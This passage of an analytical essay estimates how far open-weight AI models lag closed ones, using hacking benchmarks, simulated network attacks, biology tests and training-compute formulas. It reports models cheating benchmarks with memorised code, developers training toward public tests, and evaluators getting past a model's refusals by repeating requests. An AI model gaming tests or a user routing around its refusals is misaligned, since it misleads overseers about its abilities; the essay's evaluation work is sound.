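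With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3-Codex managed tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours. With ten million, it managed tasks of 10.5 hours, which is 3.4 times as long. At one doubling every 5.7 months, an improvement of that size would take

5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months.

So using five times as many tokens had the same effect as ten months of progress, which is much longer than the whole lag. If open-weight models benefited as much, an attacker could more than close the gap by using five times as many tokens. It isn't clear that they do, since GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of the simulated attack, and more tokens may only prolong the stall. But a lag measured at equal tokens probably overstates the delay for an attacker who can afford to use more tokens on a cheaper model.

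### Kimi K3's partial success

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. They reported that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. How far behind it was depends on what counts as success.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GPT-5.5, then three months old, had scored about 41% in CAISI's tests earlier that month. If the two rounds of tests are comparable, K3 was more than three months behind at building exploits.

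However, the score includes partial progress, and an attacker needs a complete exploit to take over a computer. K3 took full control on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. If each task were an independent trial, a model that succeeded more than 7% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of failing all 41. K3 was therefore probably close to incapable of this last step, at least for flaws like these. All 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, which Google defends well, so K3 might do better against weaker targets.

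The result on the simulated network is less reassuring. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker would need 22 independent attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two attempts using a model that succeeds 70% of the time. In a real network, 21 failed attempts would probably alert someone. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that a path to the end existed. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small,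 weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

They did not convert the results into months. They placed K3 on their overall scale of hacking ability using ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. The security company Irregular later tested a copy of K3 on its own machines, and its results give a rough date. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 is the first open-weight model to complete any of the multi-stage attacks in the company's CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.2 had completed none. No publicly evaluated model had completed one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026.

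*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) dates the start of that progress among closed models to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first to complete an attack, the lag to K3 was about seven months, the same as AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 on long attacks. Like the simulated network test, this measure requires only one success, and Irregular found the best closed models were still clearly more reliable. K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set of tests, in which models must find new flaws in real systems.

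### GLM-5.3 and the developer's own scores

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. The company said it kept the same underlying model and changed only the later stage of training (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). During that stage, the model practised hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. A developer can therefore improve one dangerous ability quickly without building a new model, which is another reason not to infer the lag in hacking from the general lag.

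Two months after the announcement, Barry and Jaeho Lee, also at Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. They used a version of Epoch AI's index built from hacking benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Release | Hacking index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
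| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the best closed models of March and April, which were six to seven months old when Epoch AI published the finding on 16 October. They were four to six months old at the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish the weights. So the result is consistent with AISI's figure for GLM-5.2, a lag of four to seven months, and doesn't show that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer.

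By October, the closed frontier was 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3. The frontier had gained 14 points in about seven months, so an 11-point lead represents five or six months of progress at that pace. Some models' scores come from only a few tests, as Mantell and Stewart point out, and a difference of two or three points between neighbouring models may not mean much.

Z.ai's own figures look better for the company. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer closed model from Anthropic:

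| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours) | 130 | 247 |

Judged by CyberGym alone, GLM-5.3 shows no lag. But it was far behind on the two benchmarks that involve building an attack, even by its developer's account. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so an estimate based only on finding flaws would understate how much time defenders have.

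Z.ai's score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench is not directly comparable with the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, because the two scores come from different test set-ups. They therefore don't establish that GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview within about five months. CAISI re-implemented ExploitBench in Inspect, AISI's testing software, and small changes in the software, the instructions or the number of tokens can move a score by several points. Even CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 varied, from 21.4% on 8 July to 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends.

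Safeguards also affect the comparison. CAISI tests the abilities of American closed models using versions with the developer's filters switched off. A company testing a rival's public service would normally face the rival's filters, and every blocked request would count as a failure. This would make the rival look weaker than it is and the lag look shorter.

Tests that use published software are also a problem, because a model may have seen the code during training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company reviewed, Pogorelec reports. Closed models also use memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily favour open-weight ones. But the follower is usually the newer model, and its training data may include more of the relevant code and discussion, which would make the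 measured lag too short.

Independent tests nevertheless support Z.ai's claim of a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an open-weight model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

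Anthropic describes Mythos Preview, announced in April, as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's researchers, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. By that standard, the lag between the first closed model and the first open-weight one was about five months.

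Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in drawing attention to the dangers of Z.ai's model, but the Firefox result supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows that the two models are equally good, because a model can produce some complete exploits while failing at many that a stronger model would manage. Mythos Preview is five points ahead on Epoch AI's index.

### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. A computer can check whether a simulated attack worked, but nobody can safely test whether a model's advice would lead to a working biological weapon, so evaluators have to use indirect methods. They may ask a model questions about laboratory work, have experts probe it for dangerous help, or run an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. A model can answer questions well and still be of little use to someone working in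 a laboratory, so the choice of method matters even more than in hacking.

The clearest comparison of open-weight and closed models is from August 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models. According to Zhang, OpenAI tested the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, on troubleshooting laboratory work and on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two Chinese open-weight models, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks.

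Taken literally, this suggests that open-weight models had almost no lag in this area, but the test may have been unable to separate the models. The best open-weight and closed models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. When many models have nearly the same score, a one-point difference could correspond to a few days of progress or to several months. The result is also weak evidence about the gap in late 2026, since every model in the comparison is now well behind the frontier.

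CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains newer evidence, though none of it measures dangerous biological ability directly. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, which is within the margin of error. On FrontierScience, which has olympiad problems in the same subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Open-weight models are evidently close to the frontier in general scientific knowledge, but these scores don't separate biology from the other sciences, and neither benchmark tests practical laboratory skill.

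CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by asking it sensitive biological questions. It recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A model that answered every question wrongly could do as badly as one that gave expert advice, so the results can't be used to estimate a lag in ability.

SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, put GLM-5.2 a few months behind closed models in both hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The hacking estimate agrees with findings from AISI and CAISI. The biology estimate is plausible, but no comparable independent tests support it.

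Even with better tests, it would be hard to determine when a biology lag began. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, which is weaker than finding that it could. If the developer of a closed model can't tell whether the model has crossed a threshold, nobody can measure how long open-weight models take to cross it afterwards.

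A regulator who falls back on the general lag could misjudge the lag in hacking or biology. A general lag of four to six months from February 2026 implies that an open-weight model would match Opus 4.6's general ability between June and August. GLM-5.2 had already matched Opus 4.6 in hacking by June, while remaining behind it overall. The lag in biology could differ from the general lag by as much, in either direction.

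## Why estimates of the same gap differ

Several groups tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro within about three months of its release in April 2026, which makes it a good model for comparing methods. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the frontier, but thought DeepSeek's published scores implied a gap of only two months. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates a gap of three to six months for reasoning. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a gap of a little over two months using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten benchmarks. AISI tested only hacking and got two different estimates of the gap.

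| Measure | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, in CAISI's reading | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate for reasoning | between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | V4 Pro was below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
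| CAISI's scale for general ability | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Epoch AI's index is missing from the table because Epoch AI's spring data contain no index score for V4 Pro.

Every row describes the same model, V4 Pro. The estimates differ because testers used different tests, ran V4 Pro in different ways and had different rules for calling two models equal. Some biases affect the whole table, because all the estimates count from release dates and compare V4 Pro only with closed models that outsiders could test.

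### Public and private tests

V4 Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on average across six of CAISI's nine benchmarks (87.8% against 87.2%), but well below it on the other three (41% against 56%). Those three were the hacking puzzles, the programming benchmark PortBench and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek had no ready access to PortBench or ARC-AGI-2.

A developer can raise its model's score on a public test without improving the model much at anything else. The test questions may end up in the training data, or the developer can train the model on practice tasks that closely mimic the test, which Cloutier and colleagues say is easy to do. Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones. If so, public tests understate the lag, which would help explain why it is nearly twice as long on private tests.

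The estimated gap for Kimi K3 also depends on the benchmark. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3 about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index. But on FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Secrecy may be only part of the explanation. The three tests on which V4 Pro did badly are also the three on which Opus 4.6 scored lowest, so V4 Pro may simply be weaker on hard tasks. V4 Pro did badly on the hacking puzzles even though they come from a public training site. But it did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, another public test that is far from solved. Nine benchmarks are too few to separate the effects of secrecy, difficulty and subject.

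Private tests can overstate the lag if closed developers benefit from access to the questions. OpenAI has had access to many of the FrontierMath problems, and testing a closed model on the ARC puzzles requires sending them to its developer's servers. An occasional leak should still distort scores less than publishing the whole test, so estimates from private tests are probably more accurate.

### Tests that are nearly solved

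On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Two models can both score this close to the maximum and still differ greatly in ability.

Suppose one model solves 97% of a set of equally hard tasks and another solves 99%. Their odds of success are about 32 to 1 and 99 to 1, and this threefold difference corresponds to 200 points on CAISI's scale. American developers gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 200 points represent almost four months of progress. One of the three mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, and the test can't reliably distinguish 97% from 99%.

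If many of the tests are nearly solved, averaging percentage scores makes the follower look closer to the leader than it is. Item response theory reduces this problem because tasks that every model solves have little effect on its estimates of ability.

Whether the lag appears to have grown or shrunk since 2024 depends heavily on which tests the analyst used, because harder tests have replaced the old ones. yaroslavvb applied the June 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to every model since 2023 and found that DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on record by that measure. Cloutier and colleagues used tests from the period and found that V3 had closed the gap, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old. yaroslavvb points out that old models all score near the bottom on today's tests and that their order is partly noise.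 V3 and GPT-4o, however, both scored too close to the top of the 2024 tests to tell them apart.

### Which abilities count, and what counts as equal

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single figure for the lag hides which abilities it covers. Kimi K3 had no lag in building web pages, where Axios reported that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old. The next week, UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind the leading models in hacking.

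According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. Developers can train for these tasks fairly easily because a computer can check the results, so an index that favours them probably makes the lag look shorter. Such an index can also change which of two models ranks higher. yaroslavvb measures the lag from the first closed model that reached the open-weight model's score, which for V4 Pro was Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6, so unless it is missing from the data, it scored lower than V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro.

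Measuring hacking instead of general ability doesn't consistently lengthen or shorten the estimated lag. CAISI found a shorter lag in hacking than overall for GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking, longer than the four months it found on its general index in the spring.

CAISI has also changed its mix of tests, dropping the abstract puzzles and adding ExploitBench by the time it assessed GLM-5.2 in July. On the eight tests that both models took, GLM-5.2 scored an average of only 1.5 percentage points higher than V4 Pro. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which is four months newer. Some of that difference may come from the new mix of tests, so the drop in the estimated gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that the gap narrowed between April and June.

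The rule for calling two models equal matters as well. Epoch AI's four months became six under its stricter rule. scaling01 applied three rules to K3, which makes it possible to compare the effect of the rule with the effect of the index:

| Rule | Intelligence Index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the closed model just above K3 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Count from the closed model just below K3 | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
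| Compare trend lines for the two countries | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

Changing the rule moves the estimate by up to 1.7 months, while changing the index moves it by more than three months under every rule. The two effects add up, so an analyst could report a lag of anywhere from five weeks to six months for the same model without making a mistake. Counting from the model above always gives the shortest lag. Trend lines can overestimate or underestimate the lag because they smooth over sudden improvements, including real ones by the follower. K3's score on Epoch AI's index was a preliminary estimate based on a few benchmarks.

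### Hosting and effort

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its scores depend partly on who runs it and how well. Testers with private tasks often avoid the developer's own service, because sending the tasks there would reveal them to the developer. They use another company's hosting, which sometimes has small, hard-to-notice faults that lower the model's scores. These faults make the lag look longer, especially on private tests.

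AISI used outside hosts for V4 Pro, while CAISI hosted the model itself. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This is a good check for short questions, but it would probably miss a fault that appears only after long use of software tools. PortBench and the hacking puzzles, on which V4 Pro did so badly, both require tools.

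Estimates also depend on how hard testers try to get a model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. CAISI gave each model the same number of tokens on PortBench and the hacking puzzles. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer can run out before it finishes, which counts as a failure. scaling01 thinks K3 needs more tokens than American models do, which would make its lag look longer under this limit.

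Refusals are another source of error. V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, mostly those that involved analysing software without its source code. AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times. A tester who recorded those refusals as failures would have found a longer lag, even though anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

AISI expects its set-up underestimated open-weight models only slightly. Its estimate of a five-month gap on short tasks also did not change much when it allowed 20 times as many tokens, so the choice of tests probably explains more of the spread in the table than hosting and effort do.

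### Finished models and unreleased models

All the figures in the table count from release dates, but developers finish models earlier. The two lags are related by

release lag = technical lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. If the leader waits longer than the follower, the release lag is shorter than the technical lag.

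The gap between when two models finished training can be much longer than the gap between their releases. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Moonshot released K3 37 days after Fable 5. If K3 had fully matched Fable 5, if Fable 5 came from the same training as Mythos, and if Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was finished, the technical lag would be about 151 days, or five months, instead of five weeks. Moonshot presumably waited a little too, and each day of that wait would shorten the lag by a day.

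Cloutier and colleagues doubt that such delays before release explain why open-weight models now catch up faster, because GPT-4's delay was even longer, at 218 days. Their argument supports the trend, but the lag measured on any given date can still be too short. Release dates are usually the right ones for judging misuse by the public, since outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. The dates when models were finished would be better for judging how far behind a developer's engineers are, but companies rarely publish them.

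Developers never release some models. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos. On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources and gave no benchmark scores, so the difference can't be converted into months. However, there is public evidence of the difference, because an Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

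Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and it lists unreleased models as a reason its estimate may be too low. Every estimate that compares published models has this problem, because it measures the gap to the best model that outsiders can test, which is shorter than the gap to the best model that exists.

This error would grow if companies stopped releasing their best models. Suppose closed developers released nothing for a year but kept improving at their usual pace, while open-weight developers kept improving and releasing models at theirs. Within several months, an open-weight model would match the best public closed model, and the measured lag would soon fall to zero, even though the real lag had not changed. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so close to the frontier in July because American companies were holding back their strongest models.

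### Why a measured lag can mislead about the future

A backward-looking lag leaves out the levels that no follower has reached yet, which tend to be the newest and most difficult. For example, DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks after 4.3 months. But on a private test discussed in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, neither R1 nor its May 2025 update caught up. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched it on that test. A data set of completed lags would include the 4.3-month lag but omit this longer one, because it had not ended. An analyst can correct for this by recording the unfinished lag as "at least eleven months", as medical researchers do with the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends.

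The wait is also longer after a sudden jump at the frontier, such as Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, K3 was about five months behind when it came out. When scaling01 extended the trend line for Chinese models, the line reached Mythos Preview's estimated score 11 months after that model's announcement. This projection is about twice the backward-looking lag, and it assumes that Chinese developers keep improving at the same pace.

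Extending a trend in the lag itself is riskier still. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* took a chart on which the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024 and extended the line to zero. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind. The line showed how quickly open-weight models were reaching levels that closed models had already passed. For the lag to reach zero, an open-weight model has to equal the best closed model available, and each new closed release makes that harder.

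### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

Critics object to the secrecy of CAISI's tests, to its choice of tests and to its position within the US government.

enraged_camel's thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, on the forum Hacker News, drew a reply from a user called ollin that set out two readings of the results. The charitable one is that DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks and that the model is weaker on unfamiliar tasks. The uncharitable one is that the US government found American models to be best on tests that only it can run. ollin counted the hacking puzzles among the private tests, but CAISI now describes them as public. The objection does apply to PortBench, which nobody outside CAISI can check.

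The choice of tests is a more serious problem, because V4 Pro's whole deficit against Opus 4.6 comes from three of the nine tests. Even the abstract puzzles don't fully account for the eight months between GPT-5 and V4 Pro, since closed models first passed 40% on them in November 2025, five months before V4 Pro scored 46%, although CAISI calculates its scores slightly differently from the puzzles' makers. In mathematics, V4 Pro matched models that were about two months old. The hacking and programming tests therefore probably account for much of the eight months, but readers can't confirm this because CAISI's table of results leaves out GPT-5.

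CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the headline of its announcement said it had found "Shortcomings and Risks". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the agency "likely has its own political agenda". It also contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows the gap widening, with the Intelligence Index, which shows it staying roughly constant.

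Part of this disagreement about the trend may come from measuring the gap in different units. A gap that stays constant in points shrinks in months if leading models start improving faster. yaroslavvb used the same index as The Decoder but measured in months, and found that the lag had fallen from almost 10 months to between 2 and 3.5 months.

CAISI's main defence is that it fixed its list of tests in advance. It could still have chosen subjects in which Chinese models were already known to be weak, and it had some idea of DeepSeek's weaknesses from its earlier evaluation.

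CAISI's other findings are better evidence of its good faith. It reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. It later estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in hacking, the same gap AISI found. Publishing PortBench would let developers train on it, but CAISI could let another government's institute run it privately.

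DeepSeek's technical report also supports a lag well above two months. DeepSeek has an incentive to claim a short lag, yet it estimated three to six months for reasoning and placed V4 Pro close to Opus 4.5, then five months old, on its internal test of agent tasks. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes this as broadly consistent with a US lead of about seven months. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the contrast between two months and eight suggests, since the upper end of DeepSeek's range is only two months below CAISI's figure. The lag in V4 Pro's general ability may be somewhat shorter than eight months, but it is almost certainly longer than two.

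### Who gains from a short lag or a long one

Developers of open-weight models have an interest in reporting a short lag. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old, and Opus 4.8, while CAISI put it six months behind. When Moonshot launched K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 counted 24 that test vision or agent tasks and none that test hacking or biology. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12, so it was not the best model even on the benchmarks Moonshot chose.

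American companies have reasons to favor both short and long estimates of the lag. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes the two companies as allies in opposing open models. A short lag helps them argue that open-weight models are dangerous, while a long one helps them persuade customers that closed models are worth the higher price.

Advocates of open models also have conflicting incentives, because they want these models to look good enough to use but not dangerous enough to restrict. Some also depend on the models for their work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

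It is therefore hard to correct an estimate just by knowing who produced it. It helps more to ask whether the analysts chose their tests before seeing the results, and whether anyone else can repeat the calculation. CAISI does better than DeepSeek or Moonshot on the first question. yaroslavvb does better than CAISI on the second, because yaroslavvb published the data and code.

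## What sets how fast other developers catch up

Other developers catch up because the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls every year. A developer that can't afford to build this year's best model may be able to afford an equally good one next year. How long it has to wait depends mainly on how much less it can spend than the leader and how quickly training gets cheaper. Shortcuts, such as training on the leader's outputs, can also reduce the wait.

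### A formula for the wait

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why it gets cheaper over time to train a model to a given level of performance. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, measured in arithmetic operations. Chips perform more operations per dollar each year, and better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

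Pilz and his co-authors don't give a formula for the wait, but one follows from their model if costs and budgets change at steady rates. Suppose that a leader spends C on training a model and that a follower can afford B at the time. After t years, training an equally good model costs C × e^(−(a+h)t), where a is the growth rate of training efficiency and h is the growth rate of compute per dollar. The follower's budget, growing at rate b, has reached B × e^(bt). The two amounts are equal when

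t = ln(C/B) / (a + h + b)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor, so a threefold yearly gain counts as ln 3, or 1.10. Suppose that the leader spent ten times what the follower can afford, that training becomes three times as efficient each year, that compute per dollar doubles every two years, and that the follower doubles its budget every year. The follower would then catch up in ln 10 / (1.10 + 0.35 + 0.69) years, or about 13 months. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would take only twice as long.

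The leader benefits from cheaper training too, so by the time the follower reaches the old level, the leader has usually advanced further. The lag stays constant if both budgets grow at the same pace and lengthens if the leader's grows faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. If the leader in the example quadrupled its spending every year while the follower doubled its own, each year's models would take about four months longer to match than the previous year's.

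In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training, so Anthropic's training runs weren't necessarily ten times as large.

### Testing the formula on GPT-5

Epoch AI's data allow a test of the formula. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.5 less than six months later, on 27 January 2026. K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about one-eleventh of GPT-5's total, and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5's 150.

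The figure for K2.5 is what Moonshot actually used, so it already reflects any growth in its budget and any improvement in chips. Only training efficiency is left in the formula. If efficiency triples every year, the predicted wait is

ln(11.4) / ln(3) = 2.43 / 1.10 ≈ 2.2 years.

The actual wait was 173 days. In that time, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would cut the compute required by a factor of 1.7. The actual reduction was a factor of 11.4, which leaves a factor of nearly seven unexplained.

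Error in the GPT-5 estimate could explain some of the difference. Epoch AI labels the estimate "Speculative", but it would have to be almost seven times too high to explain all of the difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also says it's hard to decide what should count as training compute. If a larger model generated some of a smaller model's training data, the compute used to train the larger model arguably belongs in the smaller model's total.

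However, a pair of models with better compute estimates shows the same pattern. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, in February 2025. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4.0 × 10²⁴, reached a slightly higher index score 93 days later, while the formula predicts 23 months. Error in the GPT-5 figure is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the mismatch.

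The R1 example also shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes that the follower starts with methods no better than the leader's. DeepSeek had released V3, the model underlying R1, two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes three design techniques that helped DeepSeek train V3 with a tenth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3, the next best open model. A developer short of compute has a strong reason to look for such savings, while one with plenty may prefer a method it trusts because a failed experiment on a huge training run is very expensive.

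Training aimed at the tests probably also explains part of the difference. Most benchmarks in Epoch AI's index are public, and the lag on private benchmarks has been eight to ten months. If it took ten months' worth of progress for K2.5's real ability to match GPT-5's, the unexplained factor would fall from nearly seven to under five.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

The threefold figure may be too low for developers who are catching up. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and measured only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold a year, but from the price of running open models,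 which is only indirect evidence about training.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the yearly gain at about sixfold, and at ninefold for frontier models, with a range from three to 40. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including post-training, and an 80% interval from two to 50.

How fast other developers catch up depends most on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates this rate. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that score and calculates how fast that minimum fell. The median across scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives about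 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from two-fold to 200-fold.

These are the waits that the formula predicts between GPT-5 and K2.5 at different rates:

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 27 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 13 months |
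| MIRI, expected | 20× | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 7 months |

Even the highest rate implies a longer wait than the 5.7 months observed. But the explanations can be combined. If the rate is tenfold a year and a true match takes ten months, a factor of only 1.7 remains unexplained, which is small given that the estimate is labelled speculative.

MIRI's figures are noisy. The results for individual scores range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold yearly fall, and a commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argued that so wide a spread makes the method unreliable. The commenter also suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were driving the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author removed both models, the weighted average dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter conceded that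 point and made a forecast that implied a 13-fold fall over the next year, so both expected much more than threefold.

It isn't clear how much of this gain will go to developers with less compute, because some improvements work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares current methods with an older type of network and attributes most of the gain to the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and training data. The total gain was about eightfold for tiny training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and, by extrapolation, more than 20,000-fold for runs of 10²³ operations. K2.5's training run was well above that size, so Moonshot already benefits from both changes. But if the next big improvement also needs scale, the leaders will gain more from it than their followers.

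Better training data probably explains much of the rest, in Epoch AI's view. Some of that data now comes from other models.

### Distillation

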